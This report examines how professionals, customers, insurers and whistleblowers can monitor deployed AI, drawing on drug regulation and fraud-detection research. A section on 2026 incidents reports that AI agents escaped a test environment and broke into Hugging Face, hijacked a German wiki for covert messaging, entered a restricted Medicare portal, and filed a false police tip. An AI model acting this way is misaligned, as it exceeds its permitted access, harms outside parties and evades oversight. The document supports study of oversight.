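# How professionals, customers, insurers and whistleblowers can monitor deployed AI

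## Why approval misses harms and who else can see them

Monitoring deployed AI means watching AI systems for harm while people use them, rather than during training or testing, and telling someone who can act on it. A regulator can do part of this, but it has few staff, and they are rarely present when a hospital, bank or employer relies on a system's output. Other people are present: the professionals who work with AI, its customers and victims, the insurers who pay for its mistakes, and the employees of the companies that build it. These people matter more when a regulator can learn less about a system before its release.

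### Tests and a veto

Under approval regulation, a company must test its product and get a regulator's consent, based on the results, before releasing it. Drugs are the standard example. In the United States, a drug company tests a new molecule on animals, then on healthy volunteers to check for basic toxicity, then on patients to see whether the drug is safe and works. It sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether the company may sell the drug.

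*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation by the link between testing and officials' power to refuse a product. Companies run more tests, and run them the way officials want, because officials can refuse approval. The companies must also hand over the data, which gives officials evidence on which to base their decisions. A drug company has reason to behave well even when its current products are making money, because it will have to put future products before the agency.

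The United States has no such regime for general-purpose AI models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 encourages developers to give the federal government early access to their most advanced models, for up to 30 days before wider release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). The order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

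### Why AI is a poor fit

Carpenter and Ezell begin with why approval works for drugs. The FDA regulates a molecule, which is the same in the trial and in the pharmacy. A company must register a drug with the agency before testing it on people, so it can hardly run a trial in secret. Researchers have decades of experience with the ways drugs hurt people, so they know to check the liver, for example, and have measures and statistics for doing so. The agency also doesn't work alone. Doctors control prescribing, insurers decide which drugs they will pay for, and courts impose liability for harm. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the AI industry, calls doctors and insurers a "second line of defense" for cases where official review was not rigorous enough.

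Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, does not meet most of these conditions. First, testers can only try what they think of. Their usual method is red teaming, which means attacking a model to provoke bad behaviour. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests financial supervisors ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a steep enough fall in house prices.

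A model also changes after release. Other companies fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) or build it into software that gives it new abilities, and either step can change its risks. The regulator that approved the original may never see the altered version.

The developer that builds a model and the deployer that uses it are often different organisations. A deployer such as a hospital or bank decides which staff will rely on the system and what safeguards to add. But it usually knows less about testing than the developer does, and it cannot see the developer's confidential records.

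Training could also produce a model that behaves well in tests and differently afterwards. This is worse than the other problems because more testing of the same kind does not solve it. Drug trials don't have this problem, since a pill has the same chemistry in a trial as it does in a patient's home.

Regulators are also short of people and information. Carpenter and Ezell point to banking, where US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022 and supervisors see hundreds of indicators for each large bank every quarter. AI developers have no comparable supervision, and they have reasons to withhold information and may not record their internal tests. The wider institutions are also missing or very new. AI has no settled equivalent of the prescribing doctor, and courts have only begun to work out who pays when it causes harm.

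Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approving frontier AI may not exist yet, though they do not claim that these conditions will never exist. Drug approval took most of a century to develop. A 1906 federal law let officials inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but they could not block new drugs until the 1930s. Regulators could learn what to test for from lighter AI rules, including incident reporting.

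This argument relies on comparison and includes no count of AI harms that an approval process let through. It also concerns general-purpose models. The AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style review transfers much better to single-purpose products, because testers can say what the product is for and check whether it works. The FDA already reviews medical devices that contain AI. Even for single-purpose products, unforeseen situations and changes after release remain a problem.

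The record in medicine is discouraging for regulators who hope to make up for thin testing by ordering more studies after release. Carpenter and Ezell cite Moore and Furberg's *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks* (2014), which covered the new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies (31%) and had submitted another 8 for review.

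Newer counts of completed post-approval studies differ. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* for fiscal year 2024 covers 316 studies that the agency required in fiscal 2018. By September 2024, companies had fulfilled 112 of them (35%) and were behind schedule on 75, and the agency had released companies from 64. Companies had fulfilled 69 of the 100 studies that they had agreed to without a legal requirement. *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes research on drugs approved from 2016 to 2023, which found that companies had completed 76 of 88 post-approval trials.

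That research covers far fewer studies than the FDA's own tally, and completion is an easier standard to meet. The FDA counts a study as fulfilled only when it has the final report and has confirmed in writing that the company met its obligation. So the old figure of 31% is consistent with official follow-up taking many years, much longer than AI developers take to replace their models. It does not show that companies abandon most of their trials.

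### Four groups of observers

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke a safety limit. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, perhaps because someone caught the error in time. A monitoring channel is a way for one kind of observer to pass on what they have seen.

Professionals include the doctors, lawyers and loan officers who use AI at work, and the engineers and auditors who check it. They can compare a system's output with the facts of a case, and they have the training to tell a wrong answer from a merely surprising one. They also see near misses, which draw no complaints from victims because no one was harmed. But each professional sees a limited range of cases, as when a doctor sees only one hospital's patients.

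The people harmed by an AI system are often not its customers. The AI Now Institute stresses that organisations often buy AI systems to use on other people, who tend to have less power than the buyer. A bank that buys credit-scoring software can compare this year's loans with last year's, but an applicant the software turns down sees only her own refusal. She does, however, know better than anyone how the refusal affected her.

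Insurers see claims from many organisations, so they may find a pattern that no single hospital or bank could. But they find it only after someone has filed a claim, and only for the kinds of loss their policies cover.

Insiders work for the developer or, sometimes, the deployer. They can see test results, warnings from colleagues and decisions to release a product anyway, before the product has hurt anyone. They may be the only people who know about a system that a company uses internally but has never released. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier models, lists such internal use among the ways a company could evade the rules. An insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it is a whistleblower.

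### The chain from event to action

These observers are useful only if four things happen in order: somebody notices the event, somebody recognises that AI played a part in it, somebody reports it, and somebody with the power to change things acts on the report.

Losses at each step multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that each step succeeds 70% of the time once the previous step has succeeded. Then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, of events lead to a report, and 24% lead to action. Under-reporting, the share of relevant events that nobody reports, is 66%, even though each step usually succeeds. Making people report everything they recognise would raise the share that leads to action only from 24% to 34%. A duty to report, which is a legal or professional obligation to tell a named recipient about a defined kind of event, mainly affects the third step, reporting, so it does little for a person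 who never learned that software was involved.

In 1937, doctors' reports of deaths led to a drug recall and a change in American law. A company had begun selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat, after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. *Certified Safe* recounts that about a month later doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths, an American Medical Association laboratory found a poison used as antifreeze in the drug, and the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the remaining 234 gallons. More than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The patients had all drunk from a labelled bottle, so their doctors could identify the product involved, which people harmed by AI often cannot do.

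### A triage tool that fails one group of patients

In an invented case, a hospital buys software that ranks emergency department patients by urgency, using the notes a nurse types when each patient arrives. The software did well in tests. Some months later, the hospital starts using a telephone interpreting service for patients who speak little English, and the notes from those conversations are shorter. The software tends to rank patients with short notes as less urgent, so it now places three in ten of these patients too low, compared with one in ten of all other patients. Nobody tested for this because the hospital had no such notes during testing.

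A nurse sees that the software has ranked a man who is grey and sweating near the bottom of the list, and she moves him to the top. She can easily recognise the software's part in this near miss because the ranking is on her screen. It is much harder for her to notice that the software makes errors more often with patients who need an interpreter. If she meets 100 patients in a week who need no interpreter and 5 who do, she can expect about ten errors in the first group and one or two in the second. She will probably decide that the software is a bit unreliable and keep correcting it. If she does file a report, it goes to the hospital's safety office, which can tell staff to ignore the ranking for patients who need an interpreter but cannot repair the software at the other hospitals that bought it.

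Another patient waits five hours with a burst appendix. He notices the harm but doesn't know that software set the queue. His family complains about the wait, and the hospital files it as a complaint about staffing. The hospital, as the software's customer, could find out more by comparing waiting times for patients with and without an interpreter. But someone there has to think of doing this, and the hospital then has to send the developer a finding that the patient's lawyer could use against it.

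The hospital's liability insurer hears about the appendix case perhaps two years later, as one of several claims over delayed treatment. If it covers a dozen hospitals with the same software, it may hold the best evidence anywhere, provided that the claim files record which software was running and who needed an interpreter. Without those two facts, the insurer can't recognize the pattern. An insurer that finds it can act on its own, for instance by charging more until the hospitals fix the problem, and doesn't have to tell anyone else why.

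An engineer at the developer could find the problem before any of them. While testing an update, she sorts the errors by note length and sees the gap the same afternoon. Her difficulty is the third step. Her manager wants to leave the fix for the next version, and if she reports the problem outside the company, her employer may retaliate by dismissing, demoting or threatening her. The law protects her only if her report counts as a protected disclosure, which depends on who she is, what she reports and who receives it. The recipient must then interpret a table of error rates that names no patients.

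An investigator who had both the nurse's corrections and the engineer's table could settle the matter in a day. Seen separately, the corrections look like ordinary mistakes and the table looks like a technical detail. Much of a monitoring system's value therefore comes from having someone compare reports from several channels.

### Can private observers stand in for a regulator?

The main objection to relying on these people is that they all have interests of their own. An insurer can reduce its payouts by excluding AI from its policies just as well as by making AI safer. The hospital fears a lawsuit, the nurse may not want trouble with her colleagues, and an insider may have a grudge. None of them can search a developer's offices or order a product off the market. The AI Now Institute is pessimistic about even a public agency's control after release. It thinks a regulator has the most leverage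 just before a product reaches the market, and that the FDA's ability to act drops significantly afterwards.

Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval is compatible with other forms of governance. In many fields it exists alongside liability law and other controls, with some friction, and a good case for one is not a case against another. They are replying to libertarian writers who would rely on courts and self-regulation, but the point applies equally to anyone who expects a strong regulator to make outside observers unnecessary. In 1937 doctors could raise the alarm, but the FDA was needed to collect the bottles. *Certified Safe* favours approval for frontier models and also recommends safety measures after deployment and better protection for whistleblowers.

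The reply seems right, but it depends on having a public authority for the observers to complement. As long as federal access to new American models is voluntary, someone who reports a dangerous fault in one may find no official with clear power to withdraw it. Most of these observers also come too late for one kind of harm. Carpenter and Ezell admit that learning from experience is flawed because the most severe failures could create conditions that are hard to escape. A nurse, a patient or an insurer has nothing to report until something has gone wrong, or nearly wrong. Useful warning of a failure on that scale has to come earlier, from the people who test the model or work for the company that built it.

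## Who discovers misconduct and AI incidents

Anyone who sets up monitoring has limited money and attention, so they must decide which observers to build channels for first. One way to choose is to look at who has found hidden wrongdoing in the past. That record is much longer for corporate fraud than for AI. In both cases, the company knows far more than outsiders do and often has reasons to keep quiet.

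### Who exposed 216 alleged frauds

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, tried to identify who first exposed each major fraud at a large American company between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 lawsuits in which shareholders had jointly sued a company over misleading information. Law firms file such suits almost automatically when a share price drops, so the list would rarely miss a fraud big enough to matter to investors. The researchers kept only suits against American companies with at least $750 million in assets. Because many suits have no merit, they excluded those that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. They also removed some special types of suit, and a few cases where management could not have known the bad news when it made its optimistic statements. That left 216 cases, which are alleged frauds because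 the companies settled before any verdict and almost never admitted wrongdoing.

For each case, Dyck and colleagues read about 800 news articles. A law student and at least one of the three authors independently decided who had exposed the fraud, and a year later the authors reviewed the cases again without looking at the earlier answers. They wanted to identify whoever had started the chain of events, so they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with exposing Enron rather than Sherron Watkins, who became famous as the whistleblower. As a check, they looked at share prices, which fell by an average of 20% in the two days around the dates they had picked.

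Short sellers, who make money when a share price falls, have good reasons to hide, so the researchers treated them separately. They credited short sellers with a case whenever bets against the company had risen far above their usual level in the three months before the news. This raised the short sellers' total from 5 cases to 22, so their share is partly guesswork.

In 64 of the 216 cases, the company's management or board revealed the problem. Dyck and colleagues excluded these cases because they could not tell how many other frauds such internal controls had quietly stopped. The percentages usually quoted from the study are therefore based on the other 152 cases.

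| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of 152 | Share weighted by fines and settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
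| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Employees found the most cases, but still only 17%, or 12% of all 216. Auditors and the SEC, which have a formal duty to look, together found 26 cases, the same number as employees. Banks and stock exchanges found none. Journalists were best at finding the biggest frauds, probably because a scoop about a famous company helps their careers more, so one can't expect them to watch small firms.

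Several of the successful groups were not looking for financial fraud. The industry regulators include agencies for energy, aviation and drugs, which can find false accounts while checking something else. At Northeast Utilities, an electricity company, an engineer discovered management's misconduct while trying to maintain safety standards.

### Access, money and rules

Dyck and colleagues explain the pattern partly by how easily each group can get information. An employee learns about a fraud in the course of ordinary work, while a short seller has to search for it. In their statistical model of which of the ten groups exposed each case, inside access raised a group's chance by 15 percentage points. The effect disappeared when they gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, perhaps because a big enough fraud makes it worthwhile for outsiders to search.

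The estimate is cruder than it sounds because it counts only employees and auditors as having inside access. Those two groups found an average of 21 cases each, or 14%, while the other eight averaged about 14, or 9%. The model produces a wider gap because it also adjusts for the money and career benefits that each group could expect.

Money also seems to matter. Under the US procedure called qui tam, a private person can sue over fraud on the government and keep part of the money recovered, usually 15% to 30%. Health care companies bill the government heavily, so their employees have more chances to bring such suits. Employees exposed 7 of the 17 health care frauds (41%), compared with 19 of the 135 in other industries (14%). Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. The gap remained after adjusting for whether an industry was regulated and how many layers of management its companies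 had.

However, there are only seven cases, and the same executive was the whistleblower in two of them, at Columbia/HCA and Olsten. Another whistleblower, a vice president at HealthSouth, received a 27-month sentence and may have been trying to limit the damage. Dyck and colleagues also checked whether rewards attract baseless claims. Their filters had removed 13 of 30 shareholder suits in health care and 272 of 471 elsewhere, so health care had the smaller share of weak suits. This is only partly reassuring, because an employee can make a baseless report that never leads to a shareholder suit.

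Auditors exposed 6% of frauds (7 of 114) before Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, and 24% (9 of 38) afterwards. The Act, a response to the Enron and WorldCom scandals, moved the hiring of auditors from management to independent directors. A new auditing standard that October gave accountants more responsibility for finding fraud. The recent collapse of the large audit firm Arthur Andersen over Enron also gave its rivals a good reason to be careful. Dyck and colleagues say they cannot separate these causes, but the increase suggests that people with access can find more when their duties and incentives change.

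Sarbanes-Oxley also protected employees of listed companies who reported fraud, and made those companies accept anonymous complaints about their accounts. Employees exposed 21 of 114 frauds (18%) before the law and 5 of 38 (13%) after it. This difference tells us little, because an unchanged share would have meant 7 cases instead of 5. Weighted by fines and settlements, employees' share rose from 15% to 24%. The study shows that legal protection produced no obvious surge in frauds exposed by employees in its first two and a half years, but it can't show that such protection fails.

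Employees had good reasons to hesitate to report fraud. Of the employee whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their responsibilities change significantly. In 37% of the employee cases, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. The true risk may be worse, because people who expected the harshest treatment probably kept quiet and so never entered the sample. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15% of auditors at companies where another outsider exposed it.

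### Tips about smaller frauds

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly surveys its members about frauds people commit against their own employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, which members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. These cases are mostly smaller than those in the study by Dyck and colleagues, with a median loss of $104,000 compared with a median fine and settlement of $34 million.

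Tips led to the discovery of 43% of the frauds, almost three times as many as internal audit (15%), the next most common method. Employees sent 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%, while 14% were anonymous; these categories overlap. Employees' tips therefore led to the discovery of about 24% of all the frauds, customers' tips 9% and vendors' tips 5%. External auditors found no more than 3%.

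Employees uncover a larger share of cases here than in the older study. One likely reason is that the employer is the victim, so it wants to hear about the theft and may pay for a hotline. The older study, by Dyck and colleagues, included only frauds that management itself had allegedly started, so an employee who told the boss was often telling someone implicated in the fraud.

Both situations arise with AI. A hospital whose triage software fails is like the robbed employer, at least until it starts to worry about lawsuits. A developer that has released a model despite bad test results is more like the companies that Dyck and colleagues studied, and an internal hotline will help much less there.

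ACFE's figures also suggest that a formal reporting mechanism helps. Organisations with one had a median loss of $100,000 and found the fraud after 11 months, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without. This doesn't prove that the mechanism made the difference, since organisations with one probably have other controls too. Whistleblowers who did not use a formal mechanism most often told their direct supervisor first (32%), so supervisors need to know what to do with a report.

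Frauds uncovered by tips had already lasted a median of 12 months, compared with seven for those found by automated transaction monitoring. But monitoring can only catch what somebody has thought to look for, so it is better as an addition to tips than as a replacement.

### The frauds that nobody found

Both sets of figures cover only frauds that somebody discovered. ACFE's members can report only cases that reached an investigator, and Dyck and colleagues counted only frauds that led to a public scandal and a lawsuit. ACFE's result therefore means that tips uncovered 43% of known frauds, not that 43% of all frauds lead to a tip. Employees' share in the older study would be 17% whether 100 other frauds or 10,000 had stayed hidden, and estimating how many did takes other methods.

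Surveys of who reported known cases can mislead someone who is choosing reporting channels. Suppose a company suffers 100 frauds that its staff can see and 100 that only its customers can see. Staff have a hotline and report 40. Customers have no reporting channel and manage to report only 2. Staff would then account for 40 of the 42 known cases, or 95%, and the company might spend its whole budget on improving the staff hotline when it would do better to give customers a telephone number.

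Dyck and colleagues point out that their data also omit frauds that someone caught so early that the public never heard about them. A channel that stopped every fraud in its first week would therefore score zero in their table. The shares are stronger evidence of who *can* discover hidden wrongdoing than of who would discover the most if every group had a good channel.

### AI incidents disclosed in 2026

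The nearest equivalent for AI is a few incidents that became public in 2026. They involve AI agents, models that work through long tasks on their own, for instance by searching websites and running programs.

The best-documented case began in July, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing its models' hacking abilities. Agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that its own AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. By then, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* confirms the order of the two announcements and the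 five-day gap between them.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the company's security alert to 19 July and the link with Hugging Face to the next day, although an internal team had seen related behaviour in late May. These internal dates depend on OpenAI's own account. Redwood Research, which took part in an outside investigation of the agents' behaviour, says that its task did not include confirming OpenAI's report.

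OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German-language wiki for programmers, beginning in May. Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Reuters, 4 September) that the agents made more than 15,000 edits and used the site as a message board. The site's moderator began deleting pages in June, without needing to know who or what had written them. Outside researchers came across the site in late August and recognised the agents as AI by their speed and their focus on the kind of technical question that companies use to train and test models. Linking the agents to OpenAI took further evidence, including usernames such as "OpenAIResearcher" and server logs that pointed to a cloud service the company sometimes uses.

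Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the incident only after the Reuters story. The researchers found public evidence of the incident, but it took people with inside knowledge to establish that OpenAI already knew about it.

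In the third case, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The model reached both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). OpenAI told the responsible agency on 10 September, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then made the incident public in a speech at the United Nations, and that three other government systems might have been affected.

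SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports Albanese as saying that no personal information was believed to have been accessed. OpenAI's own review found no sign that the model had reached individual records. Albanese's main complaint was the delay, which Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) says lasted months. Emails and text messages cited in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that there were also some delays within the government in Canberra.

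The other two cases are less well documented. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by advocates for AI whistleblowers, lists US government agency websites among the targets of OpenAI's agents and cites a *New York Times* report of 25 September. Anthropic disclosed on 9 October that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. *Fortune* reported in October that, in one of these cases, Claude submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

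| Incident | Setting | Who noticed first | Time to disclosure | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Internal test at OpenAI | Hugging Face's monitoring | 5 days from the break-in; 10 days until OpenAI's part was public | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| German-language wiki | Probably training or testing at OpenAI | The moderator saw unwanted pages; outside researchers later recognised AI agents | About 4 months | The researchers, through Seetharaman and Satter |
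| Australian Medicare portal | OpenAI research model | Apparently OpenAI | 84 days until the agency knew; 97 until the public did | The Australian prime minister |
| US government websites | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Press reports by late September |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | Evaluation or internal use at Anthropic | Apparently Anthropic | About 2 months until the police knew; public in October | Anthropic |

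In the three incidents with reasonably clear dates, someone other than the developer told the public first. Hugging Face was the only injured party that both noticed the problem and recognised it as an attack by AI agents, and it is an AI company with security staff and monitoring software. The wiki's moderator had no such staff or software, and the Medicare agency learned what had happened from OpenAI.

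Under the rule that Dyck and colleagues used for fraud, Hugging Face would probably be credited with discovering the first case and the outside researchers with discovering the wiki. But if OpenAI and Anthropic found the Medicare and Philadelphia incidents in their own reviews, those would count as internal discoveries and be excluded from the main comparison. Excluding them would hide the fact that a developer's own records may be the only place where such an event can be recognised, and the problem that the developer then decides whom to tell, and when.

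The delays in the table are short compared with the 12 months that a typical fraud lasts in ACFE's survey, partly because the table includes only incidents disclosed in 2026. An incident from June 2026 that takes a year to surface would be missing from it. The table also covers only two developers, and both had come under unusual scrutiny by the autumn.

One discovery also led to others. The researchers who found the wiki say they went looking for agents because of the attack on Hugging Face, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. They asked an AI model what kinds of websites an agent might be able to write to, then checked examples. After their report, volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Much of this had no independent confirmation, and the volunteers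 usually could not tell which company was running the agents. Reports may therefore rise suddenly because more people are looking, even if the agents are behaving no worse than before.

AI incident databases have trouble with the same events. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor with AI-generated summaries. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start of the wiki takeover to May 2023, while OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024. Both years are wrong, and someone counting entries would count the takeover as two separate incidents.

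### Testing incidents and harm in deployment

None of these incidents clearly happened in deployment. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal evaluation. The wiki edits seem to have been made by agents in training or testing. The Medicare access happened during a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026), and involved a model that OpenAI used for research. None of the outsiders affected had bought or chosen to use the system that caused the incident.

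So the table is poor evidence about who will notice a bad loan decision or a wrong medical priority. Break-ins and vandalism leave traces that a security team already knows how to recognize. Many harms in deployment become public more slowly, for example through lawsuits by users' families, and may have no single date of discovery. In the triage example, the nurse saw single errors and the engineer saw the pattern, so it would be hard to name a first detector using Dyck and colleagues' method.

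Incidents during testing still matter for choosing reporting channels, because a model that no customer has ever used can harm outsiders, and approval before release would come too late to prevent that. A monitoring system that accepts reports only about released products would not have accepted one about the German wiki incident.

### What carries over from fraud to AI

No single group finds most fraud, and the same should be true of AI incidents, because different people come across different evidence in their ordinary work. A security team saw the attack on Hugging Face, a moderator saw strange pages, and researchers with time to search the internet worked out what the pages were. Someone who could use only one channel would probably do best with developers' employees, because of what they know, but would have missed the first public evidence in both cases.

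The results on auditors and rewards carry over less easily to AI. Auditors of company accounts have a legal right to see the books and a standard to judge them by, whereas an AI auditor may have to negotiate access with the developer and choose the tests. Qui tam rewards come out of money the government recovers, so they cannot be paid when an AI system has caused harm without taking money from anyone.

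Fraud also has a culprit, and Dyck and colleagues argue that few frauds can happen without several employees knowing, which is why employees are such good witnesses. A developer that hides a dangerous test result fits this description well, but the triage software doesn't, because nobody intended the errors and at first nobody knew about them. Legal protection can't help employees report a problem they don't know about.

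Accounts help fraud investigators because any cash in the books that the bank does not hold shows that something is wrong, whoever caused it. Records of activity were a partial substitute in the 2026 incidents. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, and the wiki kept a public history of its edits. But such records show what software did, not what it should have done. The hospital's log would show every ranking the triage software gave, and all of them would look normal until someone compared them with what happened to the patients.

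Finally, fraud usually costs someone money, which gives them a reason to complain. Both studies depend on this, since shareholders sued in one and employers called in investigators in the other. Patients harmed by the triage software also have a reason to complain, but most of their reports won't mention AI, so someone at the hospital will have to check which software was running at the time.

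## Reporting duties for professionals who use AI

Doctors and lawyers often see an AI system's output before anyone acts on it and can recognise some of its mistakes, so they are obvious candidates for a duty to report. American medicine already has such a duty for harmful devices, but few reports about AI reach the regulator. In law, a public database listed more than 2,000 court decisions about AI-invented material by October 2026, although American lawyers have no specific duty to report AI errors. This difference has more to do with who reads the output and what they can check it against than with how the duties are worded.

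### Who must report a harmful medical device

The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out the duties of manufacturers and "user facilities", which include hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient clinics but not doctors' private offices. Health professionals themselves generally have no legal duty to report, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011).

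| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection |
| Hospital | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
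| Hospital | Summary of the year's reports | FDA | 1 January |
| Individual doctor or nurse | Anything, voluntarily | FDA | None |

The hospital's duty to report still depends on what its staff know. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), a hospital becomes aware of an event when its medical personnel have information that reasonably suggests a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, including through a user's mistake. An injury is serious only if it threatens life, causes permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage.

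Suppose the FDA regulates the triage software from the earlier example as a medical device. The nurse who moved the grey, sweating man up the list saw a near miss, which the hospital does not have to report. The patient with the burst appendix probably did suffer a serious injury. But the hospital's ten-day reporting deadline starts only when medical staff have some reason to suspect the software, and everyone blamed staffing. Even if a doctor suspected the software, the hospital's ten-day report would go only to the developer. The FDA would then learn of the injury from the developer, or from the hospital's summary the following January.

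These rules apply only to medical devices. If a general-purpose chatbot not sold for medical use gives a doctor an incorrect dosage, there may be no manufacturer with a duty to report the error.

### Errors that do not look like malfunctions

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, searched the FDA's public database for reports on 823 AI devices and found 943 from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them (63%). This does not show that the two products are unusually dangerous, because nobody knows how often people use each device, and these manufacturers may be more careful about reporting.

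In 73% of the reports, Babic and colleagues could not tell whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on devices in general. None of the reports gave the location of the event. Two recorded deaths, but neither contained evidence that the device was responsible.

The form also suits hardware better than software. Federal regulations (eCFR) require hospitals to state whether the device was available for evaluation and whether they returned it to the manufacturer. This information is useful when investigating a broken pump, but an investigator looking into an AI system would rather have the software version, the input and the output.

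Even a better form would miss some AI errors, because they are visible only across many patients. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, when only 30 of them have it. A doctor whose patient turns out to be healthy can't call this a malfunction, since the estimate allowed a 20% chance of no disease. Someone has to combine the 100 results to see that the device is wrong. The same is true of software that gets worse as the patient population changes, or that makes more errors with one ethnic group.

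Comparing outcomes automatically works better for such faults. Resnic (2011), in *Hearing on the Safety of Medical Devices and FDA Oversight*, described a computer system that his research group had applied to more than 74,000 heart stent procedures in Massachusetts. For two of seven products, it found 20% to 50% more heart attacks or major bleeding than in similar patients treated with similar products. Coleman and Pencina (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, propose that hospitals using the same AI device pool summary results from their electronic health records. The proposal has no results yet, and patients placed too low in a queue are harder to count than heart attacks. But pooling could reveal that the triage software works poorly for patients who need an interpreter, which the nurse would probably miss.

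Babic and colleagues also treat some reports as misclassified because a person made the mistake. In one case, a heart scan analysis missed a patient's disease, and the manufacturer blamed its own analyst rather than the software. An investigator would want to know that, but the regulation counts user error as a way for a device to contribute to harm, and this seems the better rule for AI. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 AI devices, of which 43 had been recalled. The most common problems on record for the recalled devices involved how people used them, and these affected 12 devices. The professionals who use a system are well placed to notice such problems.

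### How much goes unreported

The best evidence on under-reporting comes from drugs. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) covers 37 studies from 12 countries. Researchers in each study had searched intensively for harmful reactions, so it was possible to calculate what share never reached the official reporting system. The median estimate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%.

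Doctors did not reliably report the worst reactions either. In the general practice studies that allowed a comparison, median under-reporting was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospitals it was 95% even for serious reactions. The review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% were reported to the national monitoring programme. It also cites an Australian hospital study in which about 72% of severe skin reactions to drugs were reported, so reporting rates seem to depend heavily on the place.

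People often quote a reporting rate of 0.5% for medical devices, but the figure is suspect because sources disagree about its origin. Craig, O'Meley and Carter (2019), in *The Need for Greater Reporting of Medical Device Incidents*, call it an FDA estimate. Morrell, Shachar and Weiss (2022), in *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence*, cite them and apply the figure to medical AI. But Resnic attributes it to the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress.

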